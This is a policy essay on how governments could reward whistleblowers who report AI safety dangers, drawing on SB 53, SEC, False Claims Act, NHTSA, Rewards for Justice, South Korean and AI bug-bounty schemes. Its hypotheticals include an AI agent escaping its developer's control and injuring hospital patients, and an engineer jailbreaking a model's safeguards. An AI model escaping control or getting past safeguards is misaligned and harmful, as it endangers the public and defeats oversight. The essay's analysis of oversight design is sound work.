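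Whistleblowers have a more established route to a reward when a developer misleads investors. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for biological risks before release, then skips the test. If the claim was important to investors and the SEC collected $50 million, the whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of that, or $5 million to $15 million. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000.

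The SEC may not take up many such cases. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*, a March 2026 briefing by the law firm Debevoise, found that the agency had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman, although it had made companies' claims about AI a priority for examinations and enforcement. The time limit for bringing securities fraud cases extends beyond the current administration, so later officials could still use a tip that the SEC doesn't act on now.

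The False Claims Act could apply if a federal agency bought the model under a contract that required the test, and the company falsely certified that it had run the test. The Act allows damages of three times the government's loss, and a successful whistleblower usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. If the agency paid $10 million and a court treated the whole price as lost, the company would owe $30 million in damages and the whistleblower would get $4.5 million to $9 million. The company would argue that the agency received a working model and lost little. The whistleblower would also have to show that the test mattered to the government's decision to pay.

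Neither federal law would help the engineer if the company had told investors and customers that it might release models despite worrying test results.

### Awards for protective action

A government could instead pay a discretionary award for information that led to protective action, whether or not anyone had broken the law. Software companies similarly pay outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting security flaws. A company can check and fix flaws in its own software, but a state may be unable to do either when the report concerns someone else's model. The state would also need to fund the award from outside the case, such as from public funds or a levy on developers.

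The programme would have to define protective action. An official order to delay a release is the clearest example, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to block a lawful release. If an award required such an order, the engineer might get nothing, however good her evidence. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, can pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Ganz and Koch consider it as important to have an agency with the power to act on reports as to protect whistleblowers.

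Voluntary action by the company could also count toward a reward. Suppose an engineer reports on June 1 that a model due for release on June 10 can help make biological weapons. Officials question the company on June 5, and it delays the release until August to add a filter. The company may say it had already planned the delay, to avoid admitting that the model was dangerous. Officials could check this if they had the power to demand the company's release plans from May.

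The state could instead pay once it had confirmed the engineer's evidence and judged it serious enough to raise with the company. She would get her money sooner and be more certain of getting it, but the state would sometimes pay for reports that changed nothing.

Too much discretion over awards would weaken the incentive, as in the Justice Department's fraud programme. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would help, but someone would still have to estimate the value of a prevented disaster.

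### Making the whistleblower whole

A more modest approach is to cover the whistleblower's legal costs and replace the salary and equity she lost by reporting. If this worked perfectly, her expected loss would be zero, and anyone who cared at all about doing right would have enough reason to report.

SB 53 and the federal bill both give whistleblowers some help after retaliation. Under SB 53, a court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay a successful whistleblower's legal fees. The federal bill goes further by providing double back pay, but this may not include equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity.

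If Anthropic unlawfully fired such an engineer and she won her case two years later, she would have lost about $1.1 million. If the court left equity out of back pay, double back pay would be between $960,000 and $1.25 million, roughly what she had lost. If the court included equity, she would receive about $2.2 million, or $1.1 million more than she had lost, before interest and other damages. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly, citing a recent decision that stock options are not wages. They also suggest accelerated vesting, which would give a whistleblower her shares early, an incentive they compare to an SEC award.

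These remedies apply only when there has been retaliation, so if the engineer resigned because she didn't want to work on a dangerous model, she would normally have no claim for the unvested shares she gave up. A public fund could compensate her, but officials would have to decide which losses her report had caused. Ganz and Koch's proposal would also cover indirect and future losses from retaliation. For a young researcher, these could include ten years of pay at a company whose shares might rise sharply or become worthless, so any estimate would be close to a guess.

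Money also can't replace the right to live in the United States, which a foreign employee may lose along with her job. Ganz and Koch therefore recommend temporary permission to stay.

### Three cases

The approaches lead to very different results in three hypothetical cases. Each involves a large developer in California, and the table assumes that the state has added rewards of 10 to 30 percent of a fine, with no minimum sanction.

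- **A late report.** An AI agent escapes the developer's control and disrupts a hospital's computers, injuring two patients. The company has 15 days to report this to the state but takes 40.
- **A skipped test.** The developer's framework promises a test for biological risks before every release. The company skips the test to meet a launch date.
- **A risky release.** The developer runs every test in its framework and publishes an accurate summary. An engineer then runs her own informal experiments and gets past the safeguards in an hour. Her managers listen to her and release the model anyway, and the framework lets them.

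| Case | Reward from a fine | Discretionary award | Making the whistleblower whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | Up to $300,000 | Possible, even before the deadline has passed | Covers her losses from retaliation |
| Skipped test | Up to $300,000, or perhaps millions if the company misled investors or the government | Possible if officials persuade the company to run the test | Covers her losses from retaliation |
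| Risky release | Nothing | Possible if officials or the company act on her report | Covers her losses if the law protects reports of lawful danger |

In the late-report case, a reward from a fine depends on details that have little to do with the danger. If the agent had disrupted the hospital without hurting anyone, the company would probably have had no duty to report it. An employee who goes to the state on day 10 also couldn't report a missed deadline, as she could on day 16. The law requires a report within 24 hours only if the company discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A discretionary award could pay her for a report on day 3 if officials used her information to warn other hospitals.

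A fine is a much better basis for a reward when a company skips a test, because the insider can prove her case with the framework and the absence of results. A discretionary award should not depend on what the test later shows. If officials persuaded the company to run the test and the model passed, the insider would still have been right that the company had skipped it. Paying her only if the model failed would make the reward depend on a result that nobody had when she reported.

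Only a discretionary award or doubled back pay could leave the engineer better off for reporting the risky release. Under the federal bill, the company could argue that listening to her was an appropriate response. SB 53 would protect her only if she were a covered employee and reasonably believed that more than 50 people could die.

Restoring what the whistleblower lost by reporting is probably the best place to start in such a case, because nobody has to decide whether she was right about the model, only whether her belief was reasonable. This would do little to motivate a colleague who knew the same facts but felt no duty to report them. To encourage him to report, a legislature would have to offer a discretionary award, which it could limit to catastrophic dangers while it learned how to judge the claims.

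### Objections and replies

Vague standards are a problem because people can disagree about what makes a danger "substantial". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that even a company's own framework can be unclear. A reward would give employees a reason to interpret an unclear rule in the most alarming way.

Gitau and colleagues reply that a similar law for federal employees has produced three decades of case law on the phrase "substantial and specific danger". Those cases are about protecting government workers from retaliation, so they offer limited guidance on when an AI model is dangerous enough to justify a payment.

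Independent audits may help more with frameworks, because an auditor could identify an ambiguous promise before anyone had a reward at stake. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for these audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But an auditor checking legal compliance would find nothing wrong with the risky release.

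Payment could also favour one side of a scientific dispute. Suppose 100 researchers study a model and 90 of them think it is safe to release. Only the ten who disagree could earn an award, so officials might hear from them alone. Some of the 90 might start to see dangers they would otherwise have dismissed.

The programme could reduce this problem by paying for evidence rather than opinions. A log of the safeguards failing in 40 of 50 attempts is useful whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, while a researcher's email expressing worry adds little. Officials should also ask some of the other 90 researchers before they act, and they would need enough technical expertise to weigh the answers. This would make an award slower and more expensive to administer than a share of a fine.

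Companies could also call it unfair to pay people for reporting legal conduct. OpenAI has complained that California's lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A discretionary award would be milder than a lawsuit because the company would not be fined. Officials could also keep the report confidential, as SB 53 already allows by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law. The company might still lose money if it delayed a release, and it would help pay for the award if a levy funded it.

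The stronger version of the complaint is that awards could penalise careful companies. A developer that tests its models thoroughly produces evidence that its employees can report, while a rival that runs few tests produces little. If awards made test results a liability, companies might stop looking for dangers. A legal duty to run certain tests would reduce careless companies' advantage, and a company that skipped a required test would face a fine that could help pay the whistleblower.

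## Putting a value on harm that was prevented

Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's new AI agent can shut down a hospital's computers. If she tells the state before the release and the company fixes the agent, nobody gets hurt, but she would probably earn nothing from a sanction-funded reward because there would be no fine to share. If she waits until the agent has shut down three hospitals, the state may be able to sue the company for a serious violation, and she would receive part of the fine even though her report would do far less good.

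Fines usually reflect harm that has already happened, so a report that keeps a violation minor also reduces the fine. Even where a company can be fined for skipping a required test, it would owe nothing if an engineer spoke up while there was still time to run the test.

### The Hyundai and Kia award

The existing programme most like a reward for AI safety reports is probably the one for car safety. In 2015 Congress authorised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to reward employees and contractors of car makers, parts suppliers and dealerships who report defects and certain violations that are likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. As at the SEC, the sanctions must exceed $1 million, and the award is 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects.

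NHTSA's first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, who had worked at Hyundai for 26 years. Engines in some Hyundai and Kia cars could break internally, which made the cars stall and sometimes catch fire. According to the agency's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award*, which doesn't name him, he raised the problem inside the company without success. He went to the agency in August 2016. It opened two investigations in May 2017, and the companies settled in November 2020. A year later he received the maximum share, $24.3 million.

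The companies had agreed to penalties of $210 million, but they paid only part of that to the government.

| Part of the settlement | Amount | Kim's award |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the government in January 2021 | $81 million | $24.3 million |
| For the companies to spend on safety data systems and a test laboratory | $56 million | Nothing, unless they fail to spend it and have to pay the government instead |
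| Due only if they commit further serious violations | $73 million | Nothing, though the agency would reconsider if it collected any of this money |

Kim asked for $41.1 million, which included 30 percent of the safety spending. NHTSA refused to include that spending because the law allows awards only from money the government has collected, and because the agency wanted to remain free to negotiate settlements that improve safety. The decision cost him $16.8 million. Under this approach, a whistleblower gets less when more of a settlement goes toward preventing harm.

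The agency kept this approach in the regulations it issued in December 2024. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the OpenAI whistleblowers, had objected that excluding safety spending would let the agency manipulate the size of awards. In the Federal Register's *Implementing the Whistleblower Provisions of the Vehicle Safety Act* (2024), the agency denied that the exclusion was a pretext for blocking larger awards. Whistleblowers also have to wait, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Award determinations*, the agency evaluates claims only after all appeals have ended and it has collected more than $1 million.

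The penalty was for recalling cars too late and filing inaccurate reports, not for the danger itself. If an engineer reported a lethal defect and the manufacturer recalled the cars promptly, there would be no penalty for a late recall, and so no award, however many lives the report had saved.

Still, the prospect of money seems to have influenced Kim. He told Reuters that he had learned about the American law from Hyundai's training (Inquirer, *Hyundai Motor whistleblower receives $24 million, plans to help others speak up*, 2021). He had been almost certain of ample compensation, and he expected it to outweigh what he would sacrifice in South Korea. He lost his job and his ties with long-time colleagues. His account is direct evidence that someone weighed a reward before reporting a safety danger, though it can't show how many others the programme has persuaded.

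### The value of a smaller risk

An authority could ignore the fine and try to estimate the value of the report itself:

V = (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here p₀ is the chance of the harm without the report, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is the loss if the harm occurs. V is therefore the expected loss that the report prevents.

Suppose a flaw in a new model creates a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, the property damage threshold in California's SB 53. An engineer reports it, the company improves its safeguards, and the chance falls to 0.05 percent. Her report is worth 0.0005 × $1 billion, or $500,000. If the programme paid 10 to 30 percent of that value, she would receive $50,000 to $150,000.

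The award changes enormously with the probabilities, even though the possible loss stays at $1 billion.

| Chance without the report | Chance with the report | Value of the report | Award of 10 to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $50 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| 1% | 0.5% | $5 million | $500,000 to $1.5 million |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | $500,000 | $50,000 to $150,000 |
| 0.06% | 0.05% | $100,000 | $10,000 to $30,000 |
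| 0.01% | 0.005% | $50,000 | $5,000 to $15,000 |

The fourth row allows for the chance that someone else would have caught the flaw. If there was an 80 percent chance that the company's own testers would have found it in time and made the same fix, the chance of disaster without the report was 0.06 percent. The engineer did the same thing as in the third row, but her award falls by four fifths.

Nobody could check which row was right. If the company fixes the flaw and no disaster follows, that proves very little, because 999 out of 1,000 such releases would have gone well anyway. Even 1,000 similar releases might not show which row was right. The chance of seeing no disasters would be 37 percent if the risk was 0.1 percent each time, and 61 percent if it was 0.05 percent. Models also change too quickly for anyone to repeat the same release 1,000 times.

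The people best placed to estimate the probabilities would have reasons to distort their estimates. The engineer would earn more if officials believed the risk had been high. The company would want officials to believe the risk had been tiny, partly because a higher estimate could help customers or investors who wanted to sue. An agency with little left in its reward budget might side with the company.

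The size of the loss is uncertain too. If the worst outcome were a $1 trillion catastrophe, the reduction from 0.1 to 0.05 percent would be worth $500 million and the award would be $50 million to $150 million. Few programmes could afford that, and an engineer who expected to lose $2 million by reporting would need far less.

V makes more sense as a ceiling on the award than as a sum to take a percentage of. The public would be overpaying if a reward cost more than the harm it prevented, but the formula does not require the award to be 10 to 30 percent of V. That range comes from programmes that share out money the government has collected, and a prevented loss leaves no money to share. The reward needed to persuade the insider depends on her own losses and her chance of being paid.

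The formula is more useful for planning a programme than for settling a claim. A programme that cost $50 million a year would be worth the money if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by five percentage points, or the chance of a $10 billion loss by half a percentage point. Legislators could disagree about whether the programme would reduce the risk that much, but they wouldn't have to revisit the question for every whistleblower.

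### Government rewards that don't need a fine

Several governments already pay for information without waiting for a fine or calculating the harm prevented. Rewards for Justice, an American programme dating from 1984, pays for information about international terrorism. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Rewards for Justice Program*, an archived page from 2012, information can qualify if it prevents an attack, leads to an arrest or conviction, helps find a terrorist leader or disrupts terrorist financing.

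The State Department often announces a maximum reward for a particular target before anyone comes forward. It has offered up to $10 million for information on the leader of al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula, up to $5 million for one of his associates, and up to $4 million for another, according to JNS's *Rewards for Justice program offers $10m for info on al-Qaeda leader*. HSToday's *Rewards for Justice Offers up to $10M for Information on Foreign Interference* reported a similar offer for information about foreign interference in American elections.

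According to the 2012 page, the programme had paid more than $100 million to over 70 people. The Wikipedia article *Rewards for Justice Program* puts the total at more than $250 million to 125 people by 2022. The 2022 figures average about $2 million per person, roughly what the hypothetical AI engineer would need if she were certain to be paid. But the totals combine rewards for preventing attacks with rewards for capturing terrorists, so they don't show what the government usually pays for prevention.

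A government could announce AI rewards in the same way, such as up to $5 million for evidence that a developer is hiding a model's escape from its control. Insiders would at least know the maximum before deciding whether to report. But officials can only set rewards for dangers they have thought of, so the programme would need another category for everything else. Raising a reward later can also encourage delay. The offer for the al-Qaeda leader rose from $6 million to $10 million, so an informant who waited for the increase could have gained up to $4 million.

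The American law on illicit nuclear material is a closer match for dangerous technology. It dates from 1955, and the current text is in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code. It allows a reward of up to $500,000 for anyone who gives the government original information about the illegal import, manufacture, acquisition or export of nuclear weapons or the special material used in them. It also covers attempts and conspiracies, so an informant could qualify before anyone had built or moved anything.

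The Attorney General decides who gets a reward and how much, and no court can review the decision. Rewards of $50,000 or more also need the president's approval. Foreign informants and their immediate families may receive permanent residence in the United States.

The maximum was worth about $6 million in today's money when Congress passed the law, and Congress has never raised it. An AI law could keep its rewards from losing value by linking them to inflation or industry pay. Congress also made the rules vaguer in 1974, when it replaced an awards board and its criteria with the Attorney General's judgment. The payments come from national security funds through the Director of National Intelligence, so potential informants may find it hard to learn how often the government pays.

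In nuclear cases, officials can avoid calculating the harm partly because plutonium is easy to recognise and almost everyone agrees that smugglers shouldn't have it. An AI model is harder to judge because it might help one user design a vaccine and another design a weapon. Officials might need weeks of testing to learn how much help it gives.

### South Korea's public-interest awards

South Korea comes closest to paying for prevented harm in general. Its Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission can pay a whistleblower a share of any money a public institution recovers because of a report. It can separately award up to 500 million won if the report prevents a loss or otherwise promotes the public interest (Kim, Lee and colleagues, *Anti-Corruption 2026*, 2026). Whistleblowers can also apply for relief money to cover medical treatment, moving, legal costs and lost wages.

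South Korea raised the maximum award from 200 million won to 500 million won in December 2023, but only for later reports, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Public Interest Whistleblower Rewards Increased to Up to 500 Million KRW*. UNODC, the United Nations' crime office, converts the old maximum to $152,000 in its summary *Republic of Korea whistle-blower reward programme*. At the same exchange rate, the new maximum is about $380,000.

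The commission pays much less in practice. The Asia Business Daily's *The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission Awards 404 Million Won* reported that it announced 404 million won in awards for 2023. That total is less than the new maximum for one person. Later totals also include corruption cases and shares of recovered money. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the commission paid 74 people about 1.54 billion won (roughly $16,000 each), according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission Awards 1.5 Billion KRW in Compensation*. Financial News' *How much can you get for public interest reporting?* (2025) reported 650 million won for 44 people in the second quarter of 2025 (about $11,000 each).

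The Hyundai case shows how much smaller South Korean rewards can be than American ones. Kim had also reported the engine defects in South Korea, which led to a compulsory recall of about 230,000 vehicles. After he received his American award, the commission's chair said the case showed that whistleblowers had not been treated or rewarded well enough, Moon reports in *Hyundai Engine Defect Whistleblower Instructor Kim Kwang-ho "Reported for Customer-First Value"*.

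South Korea's financial regulator also pays far less when there is no fine. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Abolishes Caps on Whistleblower Rewards for Market Manipulation and Accounting Fraud* (2026) describes a plan to pay whistleblowers up to 30 percent of the penalties or illegal gains that the authorities recover, with no limit on the amount. If the authorities impose no fine, a whistleblower can get at most 5 million won, or about $3,800. The rules removing the old limits took effect on May 26, 2026, according to the Commission's *Revised Rules on Whistleblower Reward and Strengthened Sanctions on Accounting Fraud* (2026). Even a government willing to pay when there is no fine may therefore be reluctant to pay much.

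The public-interest awards are also limited to violations of 471 listed laws, up from 180 in 2011, according to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission's *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023), an official commentary. An engineer whose company released a dangerous model without breaking any of those laws couldn't claim an award for reporting it, however much the public benefited.

### Prices for flaws in AI models

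AI companies already pay outsiders for finding dangerous flaws that break no law. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the terms that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI offered in 2026. Google pays up to $20,000, depending on the type of flaw and the product. Harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and leaks of sensitive data are in the highest category, and a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research tool.

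Google's categories are a rough substitute for the formula, so Google doesn't have to estimate the chance of a disaster every time someone reports a flaw. The type of flaw indicates how bad the damage could be, and the product indicates how many people it could reach.

Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that gets the model to answer a set of harmful questions about biology. OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that works on all five of its biology questions. Its general safety programme pays much less. It had rewarded six reports since July 2025, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. One commentator thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but also suggests that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI may be keeping its costs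 down.

OpenAI's announcement required a flaw to be reproducible at least half the time, although the programme's terms leave some room for less reliable flaws with serious effects. A strict 50 percent rule would exclude some very dangerous flaws. If a jailbreak had a one in ten chance of working on each independent attempt, someone who tried it 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

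The schemes differ in how much they pay and in whether anyone must have broken the law.

| Scheme | What it pays for | Maximum payment | Must someone break the law? | Does it need a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for Justice | Preventing terrorism or catching terrorists | Varies; up to $10 million in the examples above | Generally, though a plan can be enough | No |
| US nuclear material law | Information about illegal nuclear weapons or material | $500,000 | Yes, though an attempt or conspiracy is enough | No |
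| South Korea's public-interest awards | Preventing a loss or serving the public interest | 500 million won (about $380,000) | Yes | No |
| AI companies' bounties | Flaws in their own models | $20,000 at Google; $35,000 at Anthropic | No | No |
| US vehicle-safety programme | Serious safety defects and violations | 30 percent of the money collected | Yes | Yes |

None of the government schemes in the table is clearly designed to pay for reports of dangers that are legal. The companies' bounties do pay for such reports, but the payments are far too small for an insider with millions at stake. A company is also unlikely to reward an employee who reports it to the government.

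### Choosing a rule for AI

An AI programme could pay whistleblowers when an authority acts, when the evidence is good enough, or according to published levels of severity. Paying when an authority acts is the easiest to administer, because an official order has a date and a signature. The Justice Department's fraud programme similarly pays at the charging stage. But this rule is a poor fit for AI while authorities have so little power to stop a lawful release.

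Officials could also manipulate a reward that depends on the agency issuing an order. An agency short of money could telephone the company instead, so that the company fixed the danger and nobody owed the whistleblower anything. The company might offer to cooperate quickly if the agency avoided formal action. Whistleblowers could respond by reporting dangers that officials already worried about, since those reports would be more likely to lead to an order than reports of unfamiliar dangers.

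Basing the award on the quality of the evidence would make it depend less on what officials did next. According to the magazine Unipath, the US Department of War's rewards programme pays up to $5 million for information about security threats, depending on the quality of the information, once officials have checked it. For AI, high-quality evidence might be a complete set of test results that officials could reproduce on the same model.

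An insider could make weak evidence look strong by choosing what to submit. If she tried to jailbreak a model 500 times and succeeded ten times, the ten successes alone would look alarming. The programme should therefore ask for the full record and run its own tests. She might also delay her report. If partial records were worth $2 million and complete records $4 million, she could spend two months collecting the rest while the public used the model. The programme could remove most of that temptation by letting her report immediately and add evidence later without losing any payment. Companies might respond by writing less down, so the programme would also need to pay something for a detailed account that officials could confirm in other ways.

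Published levels of severity would let an insider estimate her reward before she reported. But she would have a reason to exaggerate to reach a higher level, for example by claiming that a flaw could kill 51 people if the threshold was 50. She could also divide one flaw into three reports and claim three rewards, unless the programme treated problems with the same cause as one. If the levels depended on the damage already done, she might wait for it to get worse. The levels should instead depend on the harm the model could cause, so that a warning before release earned at least as much as one afterwards.

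Almost any capable model could conceivably contribute to a disaster, so severity alone would be too generous. The best rule for AI is probably a combination in which severity sets the maximum and the quality of the evidence determines how much of it the whistleblower receives. Officials would pay once they had confirmed the evidence, whether or not anyone then acted on it. A legislature might start with amounts like these:

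| What the model could do | Complete, reproducible records | Partial records | Detailed account confirmed in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage | $4 million | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Help kill or seriously injure a smaller number of people | $1 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Get past an important safeguard, with no clear route to serious harm | $100,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

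With complete records and an even chance that officials would confirm them, the engineer could expect an average of $2 million from a report in the top category, which would roughly match her expected loss. She would know the award amounts in advance, and the state could limit its costs by budgeting for a set number of top awards.

The formula can help legislators choose the award amounts. A $4 million award is worth paying if reports in the top category reduce the chance of a $1 billion loss by an average of at least 0.4 percentage points. If the average reduction were only 0.05 points, as in the first example, the state would pay eight times what the reports were worth. For a $10 billion loss, a reduction of 0.04 points would be enough. The legislature would still have to guess these probabilities, but whistleblowers wouldn't have to argue about them to get paid.

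Under the combination, officials could still cheat in one important way, by putting a serious report in a category with a smaller reward. Moving a case with complete records from the top category to the middle one would save the state $3 million. A panel outside the agency could hear appeals without holding up the safety response. The programme could also publish anonymised summaries of its decisions, so that later whistleblowers could see how it had treated cases like theirs.

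## False and worthless reports

Suppose a state offers large rewards to people who reveal that an AI developer skipped a required safety test. An angry employee forges an email in which his manager cancels the test. An engineer reports that the test was skipped because she finds no results in the folders she can open, unaware that another team ran it and stored the results elsewhere. A contractor knows that the company ran 48 of the 50 questions in the test but reports that it ran none. A stranger asks a chatbot to check every developer's published documents against the law, and submits all 200 possible violations it lists without reading them.

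No single remedy would deal with all four. The threat of prosecution might stop the forger, but it would not correct the engineer's honest mistake and might keep her quiet another time when she was right. An advice service like the one Beri and Baker suggest would help her more. The contractor exaggerated a real problem, so officials should still look into the two missing questions, but pay only for what his records prove. The stranger may not have lied, but he spent a few minutes on 200 tips that could take officials weeks to read.

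### Tips and awards at the SEC

The SEC rewarded 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) puts the number at 48 in fiscal 2025 and 65 in fiscal 2026. Over the three years, the SEC rewarded one person for every 400 to 560 tips.

The other tips may still have been accurate. An accurate tip earns nothing if the conduct was legal, if SEC staff already knew about it or if the sanctions came to $1 million or less. Investigators may not have time to pursue it, or the sender may never apply for an award. The SEC received only 396 award applications in fiscal 2024. Awards also tend to come years after the tips that led to them, so a given year's awards mostly go to people who sent tips in earlier years.

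The number of tips is misleading too, because two people sent a large share of them.

| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two heaviest senders | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,322 | Not known | Not known |
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Just under 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Not known | Not known |

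Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* says the pair spammed the system and diverted staff from real fraud. It adds that the apparent boom in tips between 2022 and 2024 disappears when theirs are excluded. But in fiscal 2025, tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, while the total rose by only 8 percent.

### Tips written with AI

On November 18, 2026, Jarvis reported that whistleblower lawyers were seeing AI cause a surge of tips, which they thought might eventually produce "compelling" cases. But the number of tips to the SEC fell slightly in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. The surge might have come after that, or lawyers might be rejecting most of the extra tips before the SEC sees them. Fewer tips from the two heaviest senders could also have offset an increase from everyone else. The jump in fiscal 2025 fits the lawyers'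 account, but nobody has shown that AI caused it.

The evidence is better for lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, reports that whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits in 2025, up from a record 980 the year before. Since 2024, nearly half have come from "data miners", outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud. Lawyers who defend companies told Bantz that many complaints were clearly written with AI's help. Allegations that once filled a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations, and take longer to rebut. These lawyers earn more when there are more suits, and they were judging by style, so the share written with AI is uncertain. But the number of suits has certainly grown, even though a lawsuit takes far more effort than a tip.

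In October 2024, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders predicted a flood of tips. Their essay *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, published on Schneier on Security, notes that a frivolous tip burdens the SEC but not its sender. They also warn that companies could use AI to file weak complaints against competitors. A company with violations to hide could even send the agency so many accurate but minor tips about the rest of its industry that investigators would take longer to reach its own case.

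Data miners might find less evidence in AI safety, because most of it is inside the companies. But California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a chatbot can quickly compare those with what the companies say about each new model. Some of the resulting reports would deserve attention, as did the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which came from outside OpenAI.

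### How bad tips crowd out good ones

A hypothetical office receives 1,000 tips a year, of which 2 percent are sound. Its staff read every tip and pass the promising ones to investigators, including 90 percent of the sound tips and 5 percent of the unsound ones.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips received | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Tips that pass | 18 | 49 | 67 |

Only 18 of the 67 tips that reach investigators (27 percent) are sound. The staff judge the great majority of tips correctly, but unsound tips are so common that even a small error rate lets many through.

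Suppose the office then introduces rewards, which double the number of unsound tips to 1,960 and add no sound ones. The staff pass 98 unsound tips and the same 18 sound ones, so the share of passed tips that are sound falls to 16 percent.

In practice, rewards would presumably attract some sound tips too. How many would make up for the extra unsound ones depends on whether the office has investigators to spare. If it does, the main loss is money. Suppose the first reading costs $500 and a full investigation costs $200,000. The 980 extra unsound tips would then cost about $10.3 million. It would take three extra sound tips to cover this if each one that reaches investigators is worth $5 million to the public, or 15 if each is worth $1 million. Neither estimate accounts for the cost of the rewards.

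The problem is worse for an office that can investigate only 67 tips a year. If it chose 67 at random from the 116 that passed, it would investigate about ten sound tips instead of 18. To investigate 18 again, it would have to receive 40 sound tips, up from the 20 it received before it offered rewards.

Better screening could achieve the same thing. If the staff passed 2.5 percent of unsound tips instead of 5 percent, only 49 would get through, as before. But stricter screening can also reject sound tips. If the staff reached the lower rate by demanding complete documents, and so passed only 60 percent of sound tips, investigators would see 12 of the 20 sound tips.

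### Givati on false reports

Givati, whose work on the size of rewards considers that employees may lie, argues that a false report reduces compliance only if it leads officials to punish an innocent company. Companies obey the law because they expect a lower penalty if they do, and obeying protects them less when innocent companies are also punished.

The company in the earlier example could gain $10 million by skipping a test but would risk a $40 million fine. If skipping the test carries a 30 percent chance of the fine, the expected fine is $12 million, so the company runs the test. But if false reports also lead to fines for 10 percent of companies that ran the test, the company faces an expected fine of $4 million even when it runs the test. Running the test then reduces its expected fine by only $8 million, which is less than the $10 million it could gain by skipping the test, so it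 does better by skipping.

A lie that investigators detect doesn't change either probability, so on Givati's argument the company still runs the test. An authority that checks reports carefully can therefore tolerate many failed lies, which is a useful answer to people who object to rewards simply because some informants will lie.

However, Givati's model has one employer and one employee, so investigators never have to divide their time among reports. In a busy office, failed reports can also weaken compliance. If these reports delayed good cases enough to cut a guilty company's chance of a fine from 30 to 24 percent, the expected fine would fall to $9.6 million, and the company would skip the test even though no false report had succeeded.

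Failed reports can also be expensive for the companies accused. One defence lawyer told Bantz that some clients had received government subpoenas because of AI analysis that lacked context. In one case, the government itself had misread data showing that the client was unusual. It accepted the client's explanation and the investigation seems to have ended, but the client still had to respond to the subpoena. An accusation that leaked before a stock market listing could cost an AI developer far more, even if officials later rejected it.

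These costs don't affect compliance if they fall equally on companies that obey and companies that don't. Suppose a failed accusation costs $5 million, and every company has an even chance of facing one. The average cost is then $2.5 million whether or not a company runs the test. But running the test produces results that someone could misread. If only companies that ran it faced such accusations, obeying the law would cost an average of $12.5 million, including the $10 million gain they gave up. Skipping the test would cost an average of $12 million in fines, so companies would have a small incentive to skip it.

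False and worthless reports waste money even when they don't harm compliance. An authority can limit the damage by keeping accusations confidential until it has confirmed them, and by asking companies for a few specific records before demanding thousands.

### Checking a claim about an AI model

An engineer might report that her company skipped a biological safety test, that the model gives detailed advice about a dangerous virus, and that releasing it could lead to an epidemic. The company's records should show whether it skipped the test. Anyone with access to the model can see what advice it gives. Establishing whether the advice would help an amateur is much harder, because experts would have to guess what he could already find and which practical steps he would still be unable to carry out.

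Two honest researchers might put the chance of a disaster at 1 percent and 0.001 percent without either making a false report. If the office reviewing reports treated an estimate as false whenever its own experts rejected it, it would discourage people who had noticed something the experts had missed. The office should ask whistleblowers to separate what they saw from what they fear, and require accuracy only about what they saw.

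Even a simple factual claim can be hard to check from outside. A model's answers depend on its version, the developer's hidden instructions and which safeguards are on. The developer may have changed all of these since the engineer ran her experiment. If officials test the public version and it refuses to answer, she may still have been right about the version she used.

Rare failures take many attempts to confirm. If a safeguard fails in 2 percent of independent attempts, investigators who try 50 times have a 36 percent chance of seeing no failure. They would need 149 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. An office that stopped after 50 attempts would dismiss more than a third of accurate reports about such a flaw.

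Investigators therefore need the power to demand test records, to examine the version of the model described in the report and to stop the company from deleting either. They also have to avoid exposing the whistleblower. If only five people knew about an alarming experiment, the company would know whom to suspect if investigators asked for it by name. Requesting every biological test since January would protect the whistleblower better, but would give investigators far more to read.

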